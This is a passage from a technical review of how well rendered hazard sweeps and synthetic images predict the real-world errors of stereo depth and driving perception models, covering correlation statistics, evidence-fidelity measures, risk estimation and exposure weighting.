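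| Shine, KITTI | 0.55 | −0.65 to 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Shine, Middlebury | 0.76 | −0.38 to 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Lack of texture, KITTI | 0.16 | −0.84 to 0.91 | −0.28 |
| Lack of texture, Middlebury | 0.88 | −0.02 to 0.99 | −0.29 |
| Transparency, KITTI | 0.76 | −0.38 to 0.98 | 0.69 |

All five intervals include zero, though the correlations for shine and transparency are positive on both metrics. The correlation for lack of texture is the highest in the table on one metric but negative on the other.

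### One network decides the Middlebury result

On Middlebury's blank regions, ELAS, SPS-St, CoR and MC-CNN all have an EPE between 7.95 and 8.12 pixels, while DispNetC has an EPE of 2.66. DispNetC also has the lowest EPE on the blankest rendered wall. The correlation between the rendered and real EPEs is 0.88 across the five methods, but this is due to the gap between DispNetC and the other four. Without DispNetC, the correlation is −0.13.

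The agreement is still useful evidence about DispNetC, which had an unusual advantage on both the blankest rendered wall and real blank surfaces. But the other four networks were practically tied on the real images, so the agreement doesn't show whether the rendered wall predicts the order of those four.

The correlation between overall scores has a similar weakness. The preprint gives 0.91 between the six rendered scenes and Middlebury, and 0.61 between the scenes and KITTI. The version that Zhang and colleagues published at 3DV swaps the two numbers, but recomputing them from the tables supports the preprint. The 0.91 correlation drops to 0.48 without ELAS, which has by far the highest error on the rendered scenes.

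### Does the synthetic test add anything?

A bad algorithm tends to be bad everywhere, so some correlation between rendered and real errors is to be expected. A sweep is only useful as a predictor if it improves on information the tester already has, such as the algorithm's overall score on the real dataset. The same table of errors allows this comparison:

| Hazard and real dataset | Correlation with rendered hazard | Correlation with overall real score |
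|---|---|---|
| Shine, KITTI | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Lack of texture, KITTI | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Transparency, KITTI | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Shine, Middlebury | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Lack of texture, Middlebury | 0.88 | 0.36 |

On KITTI, the overall score predicted errors on shiny and blank surfaces much better than the sweeps did, but on Middlebury the sweeps did better. The comparison slightly favours the overall score, because that score includes the hazardous pixels, and all ten correlations are as uncertain as those above. Still, the KITTI result is a reason not to treat a positive correlation as proof that the sweep was informative.

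Checking individual findings is often clearer than computing a correlation. For example, MC-CNN's bad-pixel rate was more than twice CoR's on the shiniest rendered television. On Middlebury's shiny regions, MC-CNN's rate was again higher, but by much less (37.2% against 30.5%), and on KITTI's shiny regions it was slightly lower (21.2% against 23.4%).

MC-CNN has the lowest bad-pixel rate of the five algorithms on both shiny and transparent regions in KITTI, and its EPE is practically tied with the best, although Zhang and colleagues write that it doesn't outperform the others on the real hazardous regions. One likely reason for its low bad-pixel rate is that its KITTI version had probably trained on some of the images that the annotators labelled. A fair check would use images that none of the algorithms had trained on.

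A high correlation also wouldn't mean the errors are the same size. On the shiniest television, the five algorithms' EPEs are four to nine times as large as on KITTI's shiny regions. The sweep might show which algorithm handles shine better, but it can't predict the size of the error on a real car.

### Guessing the severity afterwards

The correlation of 0.16 for blank regions in KITTI is an obvious problem for the claim of strong agreement. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare KITTI with the rendered wall at medium severity instead, which raises the correlation to 0.54. They infer that KITTI's blank regions resemble their medium setting and suggest that Middlebury's are closer to the high setting.

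This is plausible, since road surfaces and house fronts usually have more visible texture than smooth indoor walls. However, they made the inference after seeing which setting fitted better. If rendered and real errors were unrelated, trying two independent settings would still produce a correlation of at least 0.54 almost one time in three.

On the Middlebury data, the correlation with the rendered wall is 0.88 at high severity and −0.88 at medium severity. The change comes mostly from DispNetC, whose error curve crosses the others between these two settings. If severity is unknown, a tester can explain almost any result by choosing the severity that matches it.

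The inference would be easy to test without running any stereo algorithm. A program could measure how much brightness varies within each real mask and within the rendered wall at each setting. If KITTI's masks matched the medium setting on that measure, the choice of that setting would no longer depend on the errors it is meant to explain.

### What a convincing check needs

The most obvious improvement is to test more models. If the true correlation is about 0.55, a tester needs around 14 models for an interval that excludes zero. If the observed correlation is 0.75, the tester needs about 25 models for the lower end of the interval to exceed 0.5.

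KITTI's *Stereo Evaluation 2012* ranks more than 100 candidate methods, many with public code. But at least a dozen have "IGEV" in their names, which suggests they share much of their design. Closely related networks tend to fail in the same places, so testing twelve of them provides less evidence than testing twelve independent models.

The correlation also depends on how much the tested methods differ in quality. The leaderboard's first 100 methods all get between 0.79% and 1.23% of the non-occluded pixels wrong. Adding a few very poor algorithms would raise the correlation without showing that the sweep can separate good networks from one another, so a tester should report the correlation with and without such outliers.

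Real images with severity labels would remove much of the guesswork. Zama Ramirez, Costanzino and colleagues (2023), in *Booster*, provide labels of this kind for the indoor photographs that served earlier to compare recent stereo networks. They assigned every surface by hand to one of four classes:

| Class | Appearance | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opaque or matt, with no visible reflection or background | Fully diffuse surfaces |
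| 1 | Changes with the viewpoint, but reflected and transmitted objects are unrecognisable | Rough metal, glossy tiles, frosted glass |
| 2 | Distorts objects in shape and colour but leaves them recognisable | Coloured or textured glass |
| 3 | Shows objects almost as they are | Mirrors, clear glass |

The classes are defined by how a surface looks rather than by model error, so a tester can decide in advance which roughness or opacity settings correspond to each class. The tester can then run the models on both sets of images and compute a separate correlation and interval for each class. Mirrors and clear panes share class 3, so the tester would have to separate them first.

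The number of scenes also limits the result. Booster has 606 image pairs but only 85 scenes, because the team photographed each scene under several lighting conditions. Pictures of the same scene are not independent tests, and an interval that reflects this would resample whole scenes as well as models.

### When the hazardous pixels have no ground truth

Hand-drawn masks help only where the dataset also contains the correct depth. Laser measurements are often missing or wrong on glass, and KITTI's ground truth leaves out many car windows. Zhang and colleagues' transparency check could therefore use only the transparent pixels that had a ground-truth depth value.

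The missing pixels are unlikely to be a random selection. Suppose a laser returns a depth for 20% of a window, mostly where the glass is dusty. If a model gets 20% of these pixels wrong and 80% of the clean ones, its measured error is 20%, but its true error over the whole window is

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 80% = 68%

A second model that gets 20% of both kinds wrong would receive the same score. A rendered test that correctly ranked the second model higher would then seem wrong when checked against the real images, so missing ground truth can make a good synthetic test look bad.

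A wrong depth label is worse than a missing one because it can raise a model's score for ignoring the glass. An uncorrected depth buffer has the same effect in a rendered test. Zama Ramirez and colleagues note that correct labels for glass and mirrors are also rare in training data. They consider this one reason why models predict the depth of whatever is behind the glass.

The stereo half of their NTIRE competition shows how far missing labels can change a ranking. It used Booster, which has ground truth on glass and mirrors. These are the percentages of pixels with a disparity error above 2 pixels:

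| Entry | Transparent and mirror surfaces | Other surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| SRC-B | 42.47% | 22.54% |
| Robot01-vRobotit | 45.20% | 28.75% |
| NJUST-KMG | 50.25% | 18.75% |
| weouibaguette | 52.30% | 13.64% |

If the dataset had no labels on transparent and mirror surfaces, the entry with the most errors on those surfaces would win by about five percentage points.

To get those labels, the Booster team first photographed each scene normally, then covered the reflective and transparent objects with paint or spray. Six projectors cast colourful random patterns onto the scene while the cameras took about a hundred pictures. A stereo network, RAFT-Stereo, combined the matching evidence from all the pictures, and a second network sharpened the result. People then removed the remaining errors by hand.

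Zama Ramirez and colleagues checked the labels on 153 flat areas, where the disparities deviated from a fitted plane by an average of 0.053 pixels. They also scanned sample scenes with a laser sensor, and about 82% of the measurements agreed to within 1 cm.

The team used RAFT-Stereo to help make the labels, so that network might have an unfair advantage in the benchmark. The team rejects this because another network, CREStereo, scored better, but that shows only that any advantage was too small to put RAFT-Stereo first. A tester could avoid the question by leaving RAFT-Stereo out of the comparison.

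Painting works for a vase or a mirror in a room, but it isn't practical for every car window on a street, so rendered images may be the only source of complete ground truth on glass in driving scenes.

### What photographs provide that rendering doesn't

Despite these gaps, a camera on an ordinary drive records hazards about as often as they occur on that route, and in their natural combinations, such as wet roads with grey skies, or low sun with long shadows and glare. In a synthetic sweep, the tester chooses how often each severity appears, so the results contain no information about how often it occurs on real roads.

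Real optics are also hard to reproduce in full. Light scatters inside the lens, dirt collects in front of it, and the two cameras of a stereo pair never match exactly. A real window may have scratches, fingerprints and a double reflection. A renderer includes such effects only if somebody has modelled them. If a network relies on fingerprints to detect a glass door, it will do worse on clean virtual glass than on a real door.

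The most important advantage of real photographs is that they can contain hazards nobody has listed. A synthetic sweep would test whether a model mistakes the moon for a traffic light only if somebody had thought of it. A large error in an ordinary photograph can reveal such a hazard even if nobody has labelled it, as long as there is ground truth at that spot.

Neither KITTI nor Booster shows how often hazards occur naturally, because KITTI leaves out badly lit scenes, as described earlier, and the Booster team arranged objects to make the task difficult. Booster also includes 15,000 image pairs taken while walking through buildings and outdoors, which should be closer to everyday conditions but have no depth labels. A tester could use them to find out how common mirrors are, but not how often a model gets them wrong.

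### Newer comparisons

Recent studies compare more models or more severity levels. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and compared each network's accuracy on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images with its accuracy on real bad-weather images from ACDC. The corruptions were two-dimensional filters, not rendered weather.

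| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average correlation that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones when comparing models. The correlations for individual corruptions are more useful to anyone studying a particular hazard. A straight line accounts for 75% of the variation between models for snow but only 12% for fog (the squared correlations).

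Accuracy in real fog tracked accuracy under the frost filter, which overlays a picture of ice, more closely than accuracy under the fog filter. A filter's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate which real condition its results predict. The low value for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness filter makes images brighter.

The study has some of the same weaknesses as the UnrealStereo check. It gives no intervals, and it doesn't compare the corruptions with the simplest alternative, each network's accuracy on clean images. It also uses only the middle of five strengths, because earlier work had found the weakest too mild and the strongest too severe. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same kind of comparison, again with weak correlations for fog and brightness. It still presents the results as further support for using synthetic tests instead of collecting real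 images, which is hard to justify for those two conditions.

In *BYO-Eval*, Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni (2025) came closer to checking a whole severity curve. They rendered chessboards in Blender and asked eight vision-language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, how many pieces were on the board. They then rebuilt 80 of the scenes with a real chess set, ten for each number of pieces from one to eight. The number of pieces acts as the severity level and is known exactly for both the rendered and the real scenes.

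Across the eight levels, the correlation between a model's average results on rendered images and on real ones was above 0.99 for six of the eight models. It was 0.91 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and 0.75 for the 12-billion version. With only eight levels, the confidence interval around 0.75 runs from about 0.10 to 0.95, so even the weakest result is compatible with good agreement.

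These correlations measure whether one model's results change in the same way from level to level in rendered and real images. They don't measure whether the rendered test ranks different models correctly, as the correlations of Zhang and colleagues do. The paper could have compared rankings across its eight models, but it doesn't.

It is also unclear what was averaged, because the main text describes averaging the models' predictions while the appendix refers to their accuracy. If the averages are of predictions, a correlation near 1 is easy to get. A model that counts perfectly in rendered images but always reports one piece too many in photographs would average 1 to 8 on the rendered images and 2 to 9 on the photographs. The correlation would be exactly 1, even though every answer about a real board was wrong. If the averages are of accuracy, the result is much more impressive. Arnould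 and colleagues could settle this by publishing the average difference at each level along with the correlation.

The design would suit depth estimation well. A tester could cover a real television screen with a series of films, one at a time, from clear to matt, photograph it with a stereo camera at each step, and then paint the screen to measure its true depth. Five or six films would give severity levels in a known order, and the tester could compare the resulting error curve with the curve from the synthetic scenes.

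## Whether a model treats rendered and real images alike

The correlations in the previous section compare error scores, but similar scores don't show that a model handled the rendered and real images the same way. Fidelity is the extent to which a test on synthetic images gives the same result as a test on matching real images would. This definition is useful only if the tester states which result has to match.

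### Four kinds of fidelity

- **Input fidelity:** the rendered image looks like a photograph of the same scene.
- **Output fidelity:** the model gives similar outputs for both images.
- **Evidence fidelity:** the model relies on the same parts of both images.
- **Risk fidelity:** the model fails about equally often on rendered and real scenes.

A model may not give the same output for a rendered image as for a real one, even if the two look alike. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, point out that a neural network's output may be stable only for very small changes to an image. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255 and a depth network is stable as long as no pixel changes by more than 2. A rendering that differs from the photograph by 5 per pixel could look identical to a person and still get a different depth. Images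 that look unrealistic can still be useful. The artificial snow that Agnihotri and colleagues tested looks different from real snow, but segmentation networks that did well on one tended to do well on the other.

Some differences in output are harmless. At low speed, for example, it doesn't matter if a detector finds a pedestrian 200 m away in the photograph but not in the rendering. But if it misses a nearby car in the photograph and finds it in the rendering, the synthetic test hides a dangerous error. Cheng and colleagues therefore also define a safety-aware version of output fidelity, which compares only the objects that matter for safety.

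Cheng and colleagues compared detectors' outputs on 90 KITTI photographs and synthetic versions of them, treating large objects as relevant to safety. For each detector and type of synthetic image, they tested 125 combinations of contrast, brightness and sharpness. With the SSD300 detector and images in the style of the CARLA driving simulator, the number of mismatches on relevant objects ranged from 105 to 130, depending on the settings. The best settings for these objects did not give the best output agreement overall. The researchers chose and scored the settings on the same images, so some of the improvement is probably due to chance.

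A model can also give the same output for a real image and a rendered one while relying on different cues. Suppose a depth model places a glass door correctly in both, but relies on fingerprints in the photograph and on an unrealistically sharp reflection in the rendering. If the next rendering removes the reflection, the model may fail where it would have succeeded on a real door.

Even if a model uses the same evidence in every matched pair, its failure rates on the rendered and real sets can differ because the sets contain different mixes of scenes. If a model fails only on glass doors, and these appear in 30% of the rendered scenes but 3% of the real ones, its failure rate is ten times as high in the synthetic test.

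### Finding the pixels that matter

*Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) introduced Decisive-Feature Fidelity (DFF), a measure of evidence fidelity for testing driving models. DFF searches for the smallest change to an image that would shift the model's output, assuming that the changed pixels are the ones the output depends on.

The team's later version works like this:

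1. Summarise the model's output as a single number, such as the steering angle.
2. Set a target slightly away from that number, at a distance of 0.1.
3. Search for a small change to the image that moves the output at least 80% of the way to the target.
4. Record how much each pixel changed, averaged over its three colour channels. This gives a map of the evidence.
5. Average the map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells.
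6. Do the same for the matching image and compare the two grids.

If x is the original image, x′ the altered one, s(x′) the model's output and t the target, the search tries to minimise

(s(x′) − t)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′)

The first term pulls the output towards the target, and the second keeps the change small. TV, or total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so the third term discourages speckled changes. The weights w and λ balance the three terms. The search returns the image with the smallest change among those that reach the 80% mark.

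If M_r and M_s are the pooled maps for the real and synthetic images, the comparison is

DFF = (1/256) · Σ (M_r − M_s)²

summed over the 256 cells. Despite its name, DFF is a distance, so a lower value means that the evidence is more similar.

The original version finds a small set of pixels to replace with plausible content and averages the result over several random starts. Both versions use the same coarse grid. On a KITTI image, each cell covers about 78 by 23 pixels, so the 6-pixel-wide street light from the first section fills less than a tenth of a cell's width.

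The team has tested DFF on steering and road segmentation but not on depth. For a depth model, the number in step 1 could be the average predicted depth of the hazardous region. The map would show whether the predicted depth of a glass door depends on the frame, the pane or something elsewhere in the room.

### Grouping the evidence by object

*C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) groups the evidence by scene concept, such as road, building or sky, because an engineer can't tell what to fix from a difference between two maps. The segmentation network Mask2Former assigns each part of the image to one of 19 classes. The method averages the evidence within each class, then takes the mean squared difference between the class averages of the two images.

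This invented example uses four cells and three classes:

| Cell | Photograph | Rendering A | Rendering B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, left | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Road, right | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Building | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sky | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| **DFF** | – | 0.0008 | 0.0026 |
| **C-DFF** | – | 0 | 0.0027 |

In rendering A, the evidence has moved from one side of the road to the other. DFF registers the move, but C-DFF is zero because the road's average hasn't changed. In rendering B, the road's average falls by 0.04 and the sky's rises by 0.08, which suggests that the engineer should look at how the software draws the sky.

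The team applied C-DFF to 2,126 pairs of images from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2. Virtual KITTI 2 contains rendered copies of KITTI drives, with the virtual camera following the original route frame by frame. A steering model relied more on terrain, walls and sky in the rendered images than in the real ones, and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings.

The steering result warrants caution because the search often failed to reach its target. In a sample of 50 runs, the median final distance from the target was 0.40, five times the paper's tolerance of 0.08. For the two segmentation models, the median was below 0.01. Safaei and colleagues counted a run as valid if it finished without a numerical error, so all 50 steering runs counted as valid.

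C-DFF also depends on the segmentation network. If Mask2Former labels a rendered wall as a building, the evidence appears to move between classes even though the driving model's behaviour hasn't changed. The team checked Mask2Former's labels against the true ones for some rendered images, but had no true labels for the photographs. Poorly matched pairs cause a similar problem, since a car in a slightly different position shifts the evidence.

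### Similar outputs from different evidence

*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) later examined whether a model that gives similar outputs for real and synthetic images also relies on similar evidence in them. The study used 96 matched pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2. For each pair, ten image generators each produced a synthetic version of the scene, guided by Virtual KITTI's map of the objects. Three fixed models then processed the photographs and the generated images. One predicts a steering angle, and the other two, both parts of a network called YOLOP, mark drivable road and lane lines. This gave 96 × 10 × 3 = 2,880 cases.

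The team ranked every case by apparent fidelity and by evidence mismatch. The fidelity ranking combined the generated image's similarity to its Virtual KITTI counterpart with the agreement between the model's outputs on the generated image and the photograph. The mismatch ranking used the worse of the case's DFF and C-DFF ranks. Both were high in 426 cases (14.8%).

If the two rankings were unrelated, about 13.5% of cases, or 389, would still be high on both. The observed count is only about 37 cases higher, a difference the team acknowledges is small, though statistically significant.

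"High" apparent fidelity is also relative. For lane lines, the average output agreement was only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one case the team presents as faithful-looking scored 0.20. The image comparison used the Virtual KITTI picture instead of the photograph, so a generated image could rank well by looking like a computer game. Many of the 426 cases may therefore not show a model giving the same output for a different reason.

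If similar outputs implied similar evidence, output agreement and DFF would have a strong negative correlation. The table shows their rank correlations on the main pairs and on 60 pairs from two scenes absent from the generators' training data.

| Model | Output agreement and DFF, main pairs | Output agreement and DFF, held-out pairs | DFF and a second explanation method, held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
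| Steering | 0.22 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Drivable road | −0.14 | −0.05 | 0.87 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

On the held-out scenes, all three correlations between output agreement and DFF are close to zero, and their 95% intervals include zero. Either the outputs contain very little information about the evidence, or DFF is too noisy to measure the evidence properly.

To show that DFF can detect a real difference, Safaei and colleagues trained two new copies of the steering model on images with a small added patch, whose brightness encoded the correct steering angle. One copy learned to use the patch and practically ignore the road, while the other learned to ignore the patch. On 60 test images, both copies' outputs matched the original model's equally well, but the DFF from the original was 2.1 times as high for the copy that used the patch as for the other.

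This is good evidence that DFF can detect a change that output agreement misses, at least for steering. The maps are still imprecise. The patch covered 4.9% of the image, and the patch-reading copy's map put about 17% of its weight there, 3.5 times what chance would give. The other 83% lay outside the patch, even though that copy hardly used anything else. When the team replaced the original steering model's learned weights with random numbers, the new map still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the old one, so part of the map reflects the image rather than what the model learned.

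A bigger problem is that the evidence distance for a particular image depends heavily on the explanation method. The team recalculated the distances with a different method, which measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each pixel. The two methods agree well for drivable road but hardly at all for steering and lane lines, as the last column of the table shows. Under both methods, output agreement is a poor guide to evidence distance.

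Even the drivable-road result is hard to interpret, because DFF mostly reflects how large a change the model needed rather than where in the image it was. Correcting for the size of the change moved the correlations with output agreement by less than 0.05.

Safaei and colleagues treat DFF as a way to choose cases for manual review and say a low value doesn't show that a simulator is safe to rely on. Their main test covers three streets filmed with one camera, and it examines single images, not video or the car's response.

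### Trying to improve the images

If DFF measures a useful kind of fidelity, a developer might use it to make better synthetic images. The December 2025 paper reports some success with a small network trained to adjust an image generator's settings, such as its random seed, contrast and blur. On 425 image pairs left out of the training, its adjustments lowered DFF by 0.064 for steering, 0.025 for drivable road and 0.008 for lane lines, and output agreement improved for all three.

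The improvements for the two segmentation models are small. In the training data, 90% of pairs had a DFF below 0.57 for drivable road and 0.58 for lane lines, so the reductions of 0.025 and 0.008 are about 4% and 1% of those thresholds. The comparison was with unadjusted images, so some of the gain may come from making the images more realistic in general. For lane lines, adjusting the generator for output agreement alone lowered DFF slightly more than including DFF in the training objective.

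One drivable-road example in the paper shows why optimising outputs alone can be misleading. Adjusting the generator to make the outputs agree reduced the output mismatch by 74% but raised DFF by 16%. The road masks became more similar, but the model used less similar evidence to produce them.

The later study compared a baseline generator with three trained for output agreement, three for DFF and three for C-DFF. None of the nine had a significantly lower evidence distance than the baseline. Three of the nine, those trained for the steering model, also produced visibly bad images, and all 36 of their outputs failed in a separate quality check.

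Safaei and colleagues can't say why the earlier result didn't carry over. They suggest two possible reasons: they retrained the generators' weights instead of adjusting a few settings, and they selected image pairs more strictly. They also used a different search to find the evidence, which could be a third reason. To save time, they trained the generators with a shorter search and a larger output target than in the final evaluation, so the generators were optimising a rougher version of the final measure.

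The null result doesn't rule out a small benefit, because 96 pairs give wide confidence intervals. But developers currently have little reason to expect that training a generator on DFF will make its images more useful for testing.

### Comparing failure rates

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, ask instead whether synthetic and real tests give the same estimate of risk. They define risk as the probability that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random according to how often it occurs in use. Let θ̂_s be the estimate from synthetic tests and θ̂_r the estimate from real ones. The simulator achieves Risk Estimation Fidelity (REF) if

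Pr(|θ̂_s − θ̂_r| < ε) > 1 − α

The tester chooses ε, the largest acceptable gap between the two estimates, and α, the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.02 and α = 0.05, the estimates must be within 2 percentage points of each other with more than 95% confidence.

If θ_s and θ_r are the unknown true rates, the gap between the estimates has three parts:

θ̂_s − θ̂_r = (θ̂_s − θ_s) + (θ_s − θ_r) + (θ_r − θ̂_r)

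The outer two are sampling errors, which shrink as the tester collects more data. The middle one is the simulator's bias, which more tests can't remove. The procedure follows from this:

1. Estimate the failure rate from a limited number of real scenarios.
2. Estimate it from comparable simulated scenarios.
3. Check whether the two estimates satisfy the chosen ε and α.
4. If they don't, run more simulated scenarios to reduce the sampling error.
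5. If that doesn't help, improve the simulator and go back to step 2.
6. If the check still fails, report the smallest ε that would pass.
7. If it passes, and there is other evidence that the simulator is accurate, use it for large-scale testing.
8. Repeat the check as real data arrive from the system in use.

In the paper's worked example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The probability that the gap between the two rates is within 2 percentage points is 83%, too low for the simulator to pass the check. With 102 near misses in 4,000 simulated scenarios, the probability rises to 91%, which is still too low. An improved simulator produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and just passes.

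The probability rose from 83% to 91% mostly because the near-miss rate rose from 2.25% to 2.55%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios would have raised it only to 84% on its own. The 500 real scenarios account for about 86% of the variance in the first check, so rendering more scenes reduces the uncertainty only slightly.

The example ends with a near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%, estimated from 50,000 simulated scenarios. This narrow interval applies only to the simulator. The same method gives an interval of about 1.8% to 5.0% for the 500 real scenarios.

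A small real sample can also make a poor simulator look accurate. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, 500 real scenarios have a 61% chance of containing no failures. In that case, a simulator in which the system never fails would match the real estimate exactly.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that two tests with similar failure rates may detect different failures. Suppose a depth model fails on five of 100 real scenes, all with glass doors, and on five of the 100 matching renderings, all with blank walls. Both rates are 5%, but the synthetic test has missed every real failure and reported five that don't occur in the real scenes. They note that false alarms may be tolerable while missed hazards can be catastrophic, but REF doesn't yet distinguish between the two. A tester with matched pairs should therefore also count how many failures the two sets share.

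### What a sweep needs

A sweep is meant to measure how much a hazard changes the error, so it can tolerate some differences between rendered and real images. Let b(s) be the real error minus the rendered error at severity s. The change caused by the hazard is then

E_real(s) − E_real(0) = E_render(s) − E_render(0) + b(s) − b(0)

If the offset b is the same at every severity, it cancels. These invented bad-pixel rates compare a constant offset with one that grows:

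| Severity | Rendered | Real, constant offset | Real, growing offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base scene) | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 8% | 14% | 16% |
| 2 | 16% | 22% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 36% | 54% |
| **Change from 0 to 3** | 26 points | 26 points | 44 points |

The rendered sweep measures the hazard's effect correctly if the offset stays constant at 6 points, but misses 18 of the 44 points if the offset grows. Testing only the base scene can't distinguish the two cases, because their offsets are identical there.

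Even a constant offset matters if the tester wants to know when the error exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 20%, the model passes the rendered test at severity 2 but fails on real images. The offset also can't stay constant as the error rate approaches 100%, because if the rendered error rate is 97%, the real one can be at most 3 points higher.

The real error might instead be a fixed multiple of the rendered one. If it is always 1.5 times as high, the rendered rates of 4% and 30% correspond to real rates of 6% and 45%. The increase measured on rendered images is then too small (26 points instead of 39), but the ratio between the severe and base errors is correct. Testers therefore need to check that whichever measure they rely on, the difference or the ratio, carries over to real images.

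Comparing two models at one severity requires only that both have the same offset there. If the offsets differ, the models can rank differently on real images than on rendered ones. Suppose that at severity 3, model A has a rendered error of 30% and an offset of 6 points, while model B has a rendered error of 24% and an offset of 24 points. Model B's error is 6 points lower on rendered images, but adding the offsets gives real errors of 36% for A and 48% for B.

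The mismatch between rendered and real images can grow with the severity of a hazard such as fog. *SynFog* (2024) describes an indoor chamber with measured fog density and a virtual copy of it in Blender. As the real fog got denser, the colours in the photographs changed consistently. The paper's own simulation followed this trend, but the standard scattering model used to add fog to images did not. This difference is in the images, so it doesn't prove that a depth model's error would drift as well, but it is a good reason to check.

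A change in the evidence a model relies on can have the same effect. In the glass-door example, the model does equally well on both doors at first, but its error rises faster in the rendered sweep once the artificial reflection disappears. DFF might help find such cases, although Safaei and colleagues advise against requiring a deliberately altered scene to match a particular photograph. They suggest instead tracking how the evidence changes across the rendered series. Some change is appropriate, because a model should rely more on a wall's edges as the pattern on the wall fades. A sudden shift to an unrelated part of the room would be more suspicious.

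Measuring the offset directly requires real images at known severities, which are rare. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) adds fog to KITTI at visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 m because real datasets usually don't record visibility.

Fog chambers can fill part of this gap. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) tested cameras in four visibility ranges between 10 and 60 m, using a chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France, that measures visibility continuously. A tester could photograph targets there, render the same chamber at the same visibilities, and compare the two error curves. But the chamber is only 30 m long, so the results wouldn't cover the distant objects that fog hides first.

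Two severity levels are enough for a basic check, but they require four average errors, one for each combination of real or rendered images and mild or severe hazard. If these averages are independent and each has a standard error of 3 points, the estimated change in the offset has a standard error of √(4 × 3²) = 6 points. The 18-point change in the table would be clear, but a 5-point change could easily be due to chance. Using the same viewpoints for all four measurements would usually reduce this uncertainty, because much of the variation between viewpoints would cancel.

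## Using the results in a safety assessment when hazard labels are missing

A safety assessor wants to know how often a system will fail in use, and a severity curve alone isn't enough to work that out. Most real images have no labels showing where the hazards are, and assessors usually don't know how often each severity level occurs where the system will operate. Rendering provides hazard labels for synthetic images but doesn't provide these frequencies.

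### The two factors in a failure rate

The overall failure rate combines both kinds of information:

P(failure) = Σ P(hazard, severity) · P(failure | hazard, severity)

The sum runs over every combination of hazard and severity, including no hazard. The combinations must not overlap, so rain at night needs its own entry. P(hazard, severity) is the exposure, and P(failure | hazard, severity) is the failure rate under those conditions. A sweep estimates only the failure rate, and only on rendered images of the scenes the tester chose.

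These invented figures for fog show how much the exposure matters:

| Fog | Share of driving | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 0.1% | 0.097% |
| Light | 2.5% | 1% | 0.025% |
| Medium | 0.4% | 10% | 0.040% |
| Dense | 0.1% | 60% | 0.060% |
| **Total** | 100% | – | **0.222%** |

If dense fog made up 0.5% of driving instead of 0.1%, with clear weather reduced by the same amount, the overall failure rate would more than double to 0.46%, even though the sweep's results would not change.

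Zhao and colleagues use the same formula for driving scenarios. They distinguish the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions a system is meant to handle, from the operational profile, which also gives the probability of each condition. An ODD might include fog down to a visibility of 100 m, but an assessor needs the profile to know how often such fog occurs. The profile also changes over time, for example when a city builds new roads.

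Rendering every severity level on a list gives a tester complete coverage of that list but no failure rate. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing even many such faults barely improves safety.

The exposure also determines whether targeted tests find a fault sooner than random driving does. Suppose a tester divides the tests equally among ten kinds of conditions, and the system has one fault, which appears only in some foggy scenes. If fog makes up 1% of driving, foggy scenes get 10% of the targeted tests but only 1% of the random ones, so targeted testing is more likely to find the fault. If the fault instead appears only in dry daylight, which makes up 70% of driving, random testing is more likely to find it.

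### When a rough exposure is enough

To choose between two models, a tester may only need to know whether the exposure is above or below some threshold. In Zhang and colleagues' results, for example, CoR gets 4.9% of pixels wrong on KITTI as a whole and MC-CNN gets 4.5% wrong, but on the shiniest rendered television CoR gets 27.6% wrong and MC-CNN gets 59.6% wrong.

Treat the KITTI figures as the error on ordinary pixels, and let a be the share of highly specular (mirror-like) pixels. The two algorithms have the same overall error when

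27.6a + 4.9(1 − a) = 59.6a + 4.5(1 − a)

which gives a = 0.4/32.4, or about 1.2%. If 0.5% of the pixels are highly specular, MC-CNN has the lower error (4.78% against 5.01%). If 3% are, CoR does (5.58% against 6.15%). For a robot that works among screens and polished metal, the share may be so clearly above 1.2% that nobody needs to measure it precisely.

However, this calculation mixes real and synthetic figures, and the KITTI averages already include some shiny pixels. Using only real images gives very different results. With Middlebury's overall scores and its hand-marked shiny regions, the threshold is about 11%. On KITTI, MC-CNN has the lower error both overall and in the hand-marked shiny regions, so there is no threshold. The method is useful, but the 1.2% figure is not a good reason to pick CoR for a car.

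### Bounds and small samples

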